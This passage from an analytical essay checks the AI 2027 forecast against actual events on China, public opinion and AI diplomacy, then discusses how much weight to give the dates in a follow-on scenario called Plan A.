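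The story was right that the government would come to treat a commitment to safety as disloyalty. But the real government blacklisted a leading AI company, whereas the story's government works closely with one. Whether this counts as a correct prediction depends on how strictly the reader judges it. FutureSearch concedes that a forecaster can't measure how many details of a story were right or how close they came. Krier complains that the AI safety community assesses its own political predictions selectively, and loose parallels make that easy.

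The story's clearest error is its prediction of what China's government would do. Its section for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", has the Communist Party merge the country's AI projects and back a push for more compute. The authors wrote in August that this did not seem to have happened, and FutureSearch had already remarked on how little China had featured in events. The story's estimates of China's technical position held up well, though. It put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and one index showed a gap of about four months, which the authors think is an underestimate. Their figure of 12% for China's share of the world's AI compute still seemed reasonable to them.

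The authors say their biggest numerical error was about the American public. They had expected AI to become a much more prominent issue, but the survey they had chosen to measure this showed no change. They suspect the survey was a poor measure, because people do seem to talk about AI far more than they did a year earlier. Plan A depends on the same prediction, since AI dominates its 2028 election.

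Diplomacy moved faster in reality than in AI 2027. In August 2027 of the story, when the race is nearly over, American officials begin to consider what an arms control treaty for AI might look like. The real governments set up a channel for AI incidents in September 2026 and agreed on the idea of minimum guardrails in November. These are small steps, but they lend some support to Ngo's warning against assuming a race.

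### How to read the dates in Plan A

An error of pace is easy to correct for. If progress runs at 75% of the predicted speed, something due in a year arrives four months late, and something due in four years arrives 16 months late. Plan A's date for superintelligence without the Deal is 2030. Applying the whole correction to that date would probably be a mistake, because Plan A was written after the forecasts behind it had already moved later. A margin of a year or two on either side seems fair. A delay would give negotiators more time, but progress a third faster than expected would bring the crisis in 2029, during the talks.

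Political decisions don't run late in the same way. China might consolidate its AI companies next year, in another form, or never, so it makes no sense to call the consolidation three-quarters complete. From 2029 on, Plan A is largely a chain of such decisions, and AI 2027's record gives no reason to trust the year it gives for any of them. The order of the decisions and the conditions on them deserve more attention than the dates. For example, inspectors need working devices before companies may resume training.

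Plan A will also be harder to check against events than AI 2027 was. Kokotajlo and his colleagues can keep comparing a forecast with the world and adjusting it. But the American decisions in Plan A are recommendations, and most of its predictions describe how others respond to them. If no president proposes the Deal, nobody will find out whether China would have signed. The story's first two years are an exception, because by the end of 2028 readers will know how capable AI agents have become and whether the presidential election was about them.
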